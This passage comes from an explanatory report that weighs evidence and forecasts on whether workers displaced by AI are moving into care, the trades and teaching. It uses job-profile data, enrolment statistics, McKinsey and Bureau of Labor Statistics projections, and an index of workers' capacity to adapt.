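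Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements and online career profiles, has similar results for three occupations very exposed to AI. Magrini, in *Are workers changing their career strategy because of AI?*, compared the next job on people's profiles in 2019–22 and 2023–26. About half of software engineers who moved took another software engineering job. The figure was 22 percent for translators and 15 percent for search engine optimisation specialists. These shares were steady or slightly higher than before, and staying in the same occupation was still the most common move in all three.

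The share of software engineers who became managers fell from 8 to 6 percent, while slightly more started companies. AI and machine-learning engineering became popular choices among those who changed occupation. This fits the experience of the aerospace engineers, who mostly looked for work where their skills were still useful.

Online profiles are a poor source of data on people who have left office work, though, and probably miss some moves into care, the trades and teaching. A marketing manager has good reason to keep her profile up to date while she looks for another marketing job, but if she becomes a care assistant she may never update it again.

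### Older workers

Some older knowledge workers may prefer retirement to a new career. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, examined whether people aged 55 and over had stopped working a year after they were first recorded as employed in a survey. Before ChatGPT's release, those in jobs exposed to AI were less likely to have stopped than similar workers in other jobs. Most of that difference has since disappeared.

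For older computer programmers, the estimated chance of being out of work a year later rose from 8.7 to 11.1 percent. For older painters, whose work is hardly exposed to AI, it rose only from 13.5 to 13.7 percent. The programmers therefore still stay in work longer than the painters.

The extra older programmers and accountants who stopped working mostly became unemployed, which means they are still looking for jobs. The center found no significant rise in people leaving the labour force, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag found none among exposed workers of all ages. The older workers may later give up looking, because earlier research cited by the center shows that losing a job late in a career often leads to early retirement.

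Older workers in exposed jobs are leaving work more often, but the payroll records show no gap for experienced workers. Both can be true if firms replace departing 60-year-olds with 45-year-olds, or if the losses are mostly at employers outside the ADP sample. The center also warns that cuts in federal research spending may have hit exposed jobs particularly hard, which would make AI's effect look larger than it is.

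### What students are choosing

Students can respond to AI sooner than people in mid-career, and enrolments have moved in the expected direction. The table shows how enrolments changed between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, using data from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

| Type of programme | Health | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, four-year colleges | +6.2% | −12.4% |
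| Undergraduate, two-year colleges | +4.3% | −12.3% |
| Graduate | +2.0% | −10.4% |

AI is a plausible reason for the fall in computing enrolment. Enrolment was still growing quickly in 2023 and fell only after AI had become good at writing code and young developers were struggling to find jobs. But the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 would have put some students off anyway.

The rise in health enrolment is harder to attribute to AI. *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026) reports a third straight spring of growth, so the growth began by early 2024, when few people had lost office jobs to AI. Enrolment in entry-level nursing degrees had grown for about twenty years before it dipped in 2022, so part of the recent growth is a return to the old trend. The health category also includes courses in medical billing and coding, which lead to some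 of the jobs most exposed to AI. Because nursing schools turn away qualified applicants, enrolment doesn't measure how many more people want to be nurses.

Interest in the trades was also growing before AI could have caused it. Yoder reports that the number of registered apprentices aged 24 and under rose by 20 percent between 2022 and 2024, but apprenticeships had been expanding for most of the previous decade. Enrolment at community colleges that concentrate on vocational courses grew strongly for two years, but growth slowed to 2.8 percent in spring 2026, while enrolment at two-year colleges that mainly prepare students to transfer to a university grew by 5.5 percent. If fear of AI were driving students towards manual work, enrolment at the vocational colleges would probably have grown faster as AI improved.

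In teaching, enrolment at Teach for America rose by 43 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to Yoder. But the 2022 intake of around 2,000 people was the smallest in at least fifteen years, down from about 6,000 a decade earlier. A 43 percent rise would add fewer than 900 teachers and leave the programme at about half its former size.

Applications to Teachers of Tomorrow, the training company whose recruits often mention AI, rose by 30 percent between 2025 and 2026. This is the most interesting of the increases because it is recent and the company trains people who already have degrees, many of them career changers. But the company may have drawn applicants from its competitors, and many applicants never go on to teach. Teaching also tends to attract more applicants when the job market for graduates is weak, whatever the cause.

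If many adults were retraining, enrolment figures by age should show it. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment fell slightly among 18-year-olds and people aged 21 to 24. It was stable or rising in other age groups, but growing more slowly than a year before, so there is no sign of a rush back to college by people in their thirties and forties.

Enrolment in master's programmes fell by 3.7 percent. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links recent shifts in enrolment partly to new limits on federal loans for graduate students. These limits could make it harder for a displaced accountant to pay for a postgraduate teaching course. If she trained with a private company such as Teachers of Tomorrow, or joined an apprenticeship with no college classes, she would not appear in these figures.

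### Looking for displaced professionals in care, the trades and teaching

None of these sources shows displaced professionals entering care, the trades or teaching in large numbers. The best evidence against a big movement is that workers in exposed occupations were less likely to move to less exposed ones in early 2025 than in 2018. The payroll records, which run to June 2026, show no meaningful change in how often people switch between more and less exposed occupations, but they follow people only within the sampled firms.

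A small movement of workers could easily go unnoticed in the household survey. If 20,000 displaced office workers became teachers in a year, the survey would probably include about nine of them, too few to distinguish from chance variation. If a million did, it would include about 450, which researchers would almost certainly notice. The surveys are evidence against absorption on the scale that Farley and others predict, but they can't rule out a smaller flow that would matter a good deal to some schools and hospitals.

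Training also takes time. Someone who lost an office job in early 2025, spent a year on science courses and began an accelerated nursing degree in autumn 2026 would not appear in the data as a nurse until late 2027 or 2028. A new electrical apprentice would not qualify until the 2030s. Teaching and direct care take much less time to enter, so a large movement into either should already be visible if it had begun when hiring first weakened.

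The enrolment figures would include the nursing student sooner, but they do not record her previous occupation. The published totals do not distinguish a laid-off accountant of 40 from a hospital receptionist of 40 who always meant to become a nurse. Colleges and apprenticeship programmes could fix this cheaply by asking each new student for their last occupation and why they left it.

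## Forecasts of how many workers could move

Few displaced professionals have moved into care, the trades or teaching so far, so estimates of how many could do so have to come from forecasts. Forecasters usually estimate how many jobs each occupation will gain or lose, then look for growing occupations whose skills, pay and entry requirements might suit people from the shrinking ones.

### McKinsey's routes between occupations

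In a report for the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, Ramírez and colleagues estimate that automation could reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million American jobs by 2035, while other growth adds about 41 million. Only 11 million people, or 7 percent of employees, would have to change occupation, because much of the loss and growth happens within the same occupations. For example, if software replaced 30 of every 100 accountants but lower prices brought in enough work for 25, only five would have to leave accountancy.

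The estimate of 11 million is sensitive to the size of that offset. By rough subtraction, the offset must make up for about 25 million of the 36 million lost jobs. If it made up for only 20 million, 16 million people would have to move, which is the top of McKinsey's range of 6 to 16 million.

McKinsey then scores each possible move on four conditions:

1. whether demand for the new occupation is growing
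2. what share of the skills it requires the worker already has
3. whether the worker's pay would hold up
4. how long it takes to get any credential the law requires

About 14 percent of the 11 million (1.5 million people) could move easily, according to Neely (2026), in *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*. They have a "direct" route, which takes less than six months of training and involves no pay cut. Another 41 percent have a "winding" route, with up to two years of retraining. The remaining 45 percent (about 5 million people) would struggle because they have only an "unpaved" route, with large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credentials.

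*McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026) gives two examples of how the scoring works. A dishwasher has only about 20 percent of the skills of a home health aide and would need a month of instruction. An administrative assistant already does tasks that make up about 58 percent of a project manager's work and would earn more in that job, but many employers want project managers to have a degree and a professional certificate.

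McKinsey's example of a good move for an administrative assistant is to project manager, which is another office job. Project managers schedule work, record decisions and forecast costs. AI can also do these tasks, so an assistant could spend years earning the degree for the job and then be displaced again.

Catlin reports that 38 percent of growing jobs legally require a credential and that employers prefer one in another 47 percent. Employers could therefore remove more than half of these barriers themselves. That would help someone who wants to manage projects, but nurses, public school teachers and most electricians need a licence by law.

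About 770,000 people a year would have to move between broad fields, such as from retail to health care, according to *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026). That is 3.6 times the historical average, which works out to about 214,000. Many millions of Americans change occupation every year, so McKinsey is presumably counting net movement between fields. About 788,000 people a year made similar moves between 2019 and 2022, without lasting damage. But employers were badly short of staff for much of that period, and McKinsey expects the higher rate to last a decade.

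Gioino reports that low-paid workers are 7.6 times as likely as high-paid ones to need a new occupation. Many of the 11 million would come from shops, warehouses and transport. They would compete with displaced office workers for the jobs that are easiest to enter. In health care support, 92 percent of jobs are in the bottom two fifths of the pay scale.

McKinsey calls these figures model outputs, and it sells advice to companies reorganising their workforces. Its earlier forecasts are also a reason for caution. In 2021 it expected 100 million workers in eight countries to need new occupations, according to Axios' *100 million workers — displaced* (2021). In 2023 it forecast 12 million career switches in the United States by 2030. The new figure is slightly lower and its deadline is five years later, so the implied pace drops from about 1.7 million moves a year to 1.1 million, even though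 AI has become far more capable. Surveys up to early 2025 found no rise in the share of exposed workers changing occupation, which suggests the 2023 forecast was too high or too early.

None of McKinsey's four conditions concerns the number of training places. Any one of 100,000 accountants might be able to take a two-year route into nursing, but there may not be enough places for all of them.

### Who has the means to adapt

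Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, score the workers in each occupation on how well they could cope with losing their jobs, whereas McKinsey scores moves between occupations. Their index of "adaptive capacity" covers 356 occupations and gives equal weight to savings, transferable skills, the density of jobs where the workers live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers an occupation's score.

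Savings here means money people can get at quickly, so it leaves out homes, cars and businesses and subtracts unsecured debts. The score for transferable skills is:

*T* = Σ *E* × *S* × (1 + *g*) / Σ *E* × (1 + *g*)

*E* is the number of people employed in another occupation, *S* is how similar its skills are on a scale from 0 to 1, and *g* is its projected growth over ten years. Suppose there are only two other occupations. One employs 100 people and has a similarity of 0.9 and no projected growth. The other employs 300 people and has a similarity of 0.5 and projected growth of 10 percent. The score is (90 + 165) / (100 + 330), or about 0.59.

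Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, average them and rank occupations by the average. A score of 14 means workers in the occupation have more capacity to adapt than 14 percent of American workers. The table shows some occupations from the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
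| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

Of the 37.1 million workers in that most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for that capacity, and most of them do clerical work. About 5.2 million of these workers, or 86 percent, are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

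Manning and Aguirre find the same broad division between clerks and professionals when they build the index in other ways, but the size of the vulnerable group is less certain. They put it at 3.3 million in another version of the study. An occupation's average can also hide large differences between workers, for instance between a 30-year-old developer in San Francisco and a 56-year-old developer who has spent a whole career at a small firm in Ohio.

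### Whether savings and transferable skills help with a licence

A high score on the index means that someone is likely to find another job without losing much, but she may still be unable to become a nurse. The formula counts a nursing job as equally reachable whether or not the law requires a degree for it, and none of the four components covers licences.

Savings help workers take courses that pay no wage. A developer with $150,000 saved could pay $50,000 in tuition and live on $50,000 a year through a two-year nursing course. A secretary with $5,000 could not get through the same course on her savings, even if her tuition were much lower. Savings matter less on routes that pay a wage from the start, such as an apprenticeship.

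But savings also let people wait for their old kind of work. In Manning and Aguirre's review, people with more money after a layoff search for longer but usually earn little or no more in their next job. In one study, severance worth two months' earnings did not meaningfully raise later wages. Nine more weeks of unemployment benefits raised later wages by 0.5 percent in Austria, while a German study found that longer benefits lowered them.

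Living in a big city similarly makes a good job easier to find, but research that Manning and Aguirre cite shows that displaced workers in denser areas are less likely to change occupation, because they can more often find the same work nearby. Two of the four components may therefore partly measure how well someone can avoid moving into care, the trades or teaching.

Transferable skills may help a career changer pass an entrance test or do well in the new job, but they don't shorten an apprenticeship or count as clinical hours. The aerospace engineers who took California's mathematics test for teachers had the skills the schools wanted, but they all failed it.

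Savings explain more of the professionals' advantage than skills do. Across occupations, AI exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.23 with transferable skills. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.) Accountants and computer programmers have plenty of savings but only moderate scores among exposed occupations, because they are relatively specialised or older.

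The people who would gain most from a licence are therefore often the least able to pay for one. Grants for living costs would help a secretary more than a marketing manager, but the secretary would still need a college place.

Manning and colleagues also warn that the index works best when few people lose their jobs at once. Most of the evidence behind it comes from local layoffs, when related occupations were still hiring. If many clerks moved into childcare, for example, childcare workers might become more vulnerable too, although AI can do little of their work.

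### How many openings there will be

The newest official figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), show the American economy adding 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. That is a rise of 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the previous decade. Health care and social assistance account for more than a third of the new jobs. Office and administrative support is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, the most of any occupational group but only 4 percent of its total.

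McKinsey's figures suggest that the decline could be far larger. Catlin writes that automation could take on 80 percent of the hours in office support. That group has roughly 19 million jobs, so those hours equal the work of about 15 million people, twenty times the decline that the Bureau projects. However, the 80 percent is what machines could do, and employers may not automate all of it.

If the Bureau is right, other fields would have few displaced office workers to absorb. It projects a loss of 752,100 office jobs over ten years, or about 75,000 a year, and at a normal rate of retirement several times that many office workers stop working each year anyway.

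But the Bureau's projections can't show that displaced workers would find jobs, because the Bureau assumes full employment in 2035. It also assumes that technology will advance at about its past pace. If AI makes technology advance much faster, the Bureau says, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The projections are still useful for judging how many jobs care, teaching and the trades would offer if nothing unusual happened.

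The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the average number of openings a year for each occupation. Its *Occupational openings and separations* explains that this is the number of new posts plus the number of people who leave the occupation, whether they retire or go into other work. If a hospital adds 10 nursing posts in a year when 50 of its nurses retire and 30 change occupation, it has 90 openings but ends the year with only 10 more nurses.

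The table gives figures for the destination occupations. The figures for nurses come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and those for electricians come from its publication *Electricians*. The figures for aides are also the Bureau's, as quoted in a care company's press release in Washington City Paper. The figures for teachers and plumbers are approximate and come from the previous round of projections, for 2024 to 2034.

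| Occupation | Openings a year | New posts | Replacing people who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 760,500 | 84,700 | 675,800 |
| Teachers, kindergarten to high school | About 210,000 | None | About 210,000 |
| Registered nurses | 180,800 | 19,500 | 161,300 |
| Electricians | 72,700 | 7,600 | 65,100 |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | About 44,000 | About 2,000 | About 42,000 |
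| Total | About 1,268,000 | About 114,000 | About 1,154,000 |

Only about 9 percent of the openings are new jobs, and 60 percent of all openings are for aides, the lowest-paid occupation in the table. *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025), by PHI, a research group that campaigns for better care jobs, counts 9.7 million openings in direct care. This figure is higher partly because it includes nursing assistants.

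The 7.6 million openings for home health and personal care aides over ten years include only 847,300 new jobs. The rest come from aides leaving the occupation. Roughly one in seven leaves each year, so the same post may come up several times in a decade. If a displaced clerk becomes an aide and leaves after a year to work in a shop, her post counts as a second opening.

### Existing entrants and displaced workers

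Other people already fill most of these openings. More than 180,000 graduates of American nursing programmes take the licensing exam for the first time each year, and about nine in ten pass. They could fill roughly 90 percent of the 180,800 nursing openings, not counting nurses who trained abroad. About 150,000 people a year finish teacher training, and some former teachers return. The trades may have more room, since formal programmes train too few people to fill the openings, though others learn on the job.

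If displaced workers took every new post and a quarter of the openings created by people leaving, they would get about 400,000 jobs a year, or 150,000 excluding aide jobs. A quarter seems generous for nursing and about right for teaching, and it may be too low for the trades. The next table compares these totals with four rates of displacement: McKinsey's central and highest estimates, and the peaks of Levy Yeyati's slower and faster transitions.

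| Pace of displacement | Workers a year | Share absorbed if they took every opening | Share absorbed under the assumption above | Same, without aides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, central | 1.1 million | All | 37% | 14% |
| McKinsey, highest | 1.6 million | 79% | 25% | 9% |
| Levy Yeyati, slower peak | 4 million | 32% | 10% | 4% |
| Levy Yeyati, faster peak | 14 million | 9% | 3% | 1% |

At McKinsey's central pace, care, the trades and teaching could absorb a meaningful share of displaced workers, though mostly in low-paid care work. Others could find jobs elsewhere. The Bureau projects 926,700 new jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, and faster job growth in computing occupations than in the economy as a whole, so a displaced developer might be able to stay in computing. At either of Levy Yeyati's peaks, the three fields could take only a small minority of displaced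 workers, even if those workers got every opening. Fewer people would lose their jobs in the years before and after those peaks.

Even the 400,000 figure depends on more training than now exists. It includes about 60,000 new nurses a year, nearly three times the number who now graduate from accelerated and entry-level master's programmes for people with degrees in other fields.

A bigger weakness is that most openings depend on people leaving, and fewer people leave when other jobs are scarce. An aide who might have taken a receptionist's job would stay if AI had replaced receptionists. Nurses put off retirement after 2008, and a teacher whose husband has just lost an office job may do the same. If the number of people leaving the occupations in the table fell by a fifth, there would be about 231,000 fewer openings a year, twice the number of new posts.

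Lower immigration could have the opposite effect. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) notes that other reports have linked the recent drop in immigration to slower job growth. Immigrants make up a large share of aides, so if fewer arrived, care agencies would have more vacancies for people already in the country.

Displaced workers also need jobs near where they live. Gioino reports that 76 percent of growing jobs require in-person work. Manning and Aguirre find the largest shares of vulnerable clerical workers in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many administrators. These places have hospitals and schools, but the smaller ones may have no nursing course with openings and few contractors who take apprentices.

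### What could reduce demand

The projections for teaching are already weak because there are fewer children. About 3.6 million babies were born in the United States in 2024, down from 4.3 million in 2007. If the number of pupils fell by 5 percent and class sizes stayed the same, public schools would need about 160,000 fewer teachers out of roughly 3.2 million. The Bureau's projections already allow for some of this decline, so subtracting all 160,000 from them would count part of it twice. States could keep more teachers and reduce class sizes instead, but they would have to pay for this when layoffs might be cutting their tax revenue.

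Care has the opposite demographic outlook because the number of old people is rising, but their need for care creates jobs only if someone pays for it. In 2025 Congress cut planned federal spending on Medicaid by roughly $900 billion over ten years, and states may respond by covering fewer hours of home care. If only half of the projected growth in aides' jobs happened, there would be about 42,000 fewer openings a year. That is a small part of the 760,500 openings but more than a third of all the new posts in the destination occupations.

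For electricians, the main uncertainty is construction. The Bureau expects data centres and the power grid they depend on to create work for electricians, but it projects only 75,900 additional jobs in ten years. If the end of the data-centre boom only cancelled that growth, it would matter little, because about 65,000 electricians a year would still leave and need replacing. A slump that cut the number of electricians by 10 percent would be much worse, removing 82,100 jobs, more than a full year of openings. Such a fall is plausible, since American construction employment fell by nearly 30 percent between 2006 and 2011. An office worker who started an apprenticeship at the height of a boom could easily lose it halfway through.

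AI could also reduce the need for workers in care, the trades and teaching. If nurses spent a quarter of their time on records and AI halved that time, hospitals could provide the same care with one eighth fewer nurses. That is a reduction of about 425,000, more than twice the growth the Bureau projects over the decade. Hospitals could also keep the nurses and give patients more attention. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as registered nurses* lists several reasons to expect hospitals to keep them, including staffing levels set by law, an ageing population and the physical nature of much of the work. It also notes that less paperwork might make nursing a better job.

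Automating the physical work would take capable robots as well as software, and the Bureau's projections assume no sudden advance in either. That assumption may be reasonable through 2035, but many people who retrain need the new job to last much longer. A 40-year-old who begins an electrical apprenticeship in 2028 would qualify in about 2033 and retire in 2055, twenty years after the McKinsey and Bureau forecasts end. A 58-year-old who becomes a home health aide needs the work for only nine years, so robots are much less likely to replace her before she retires.
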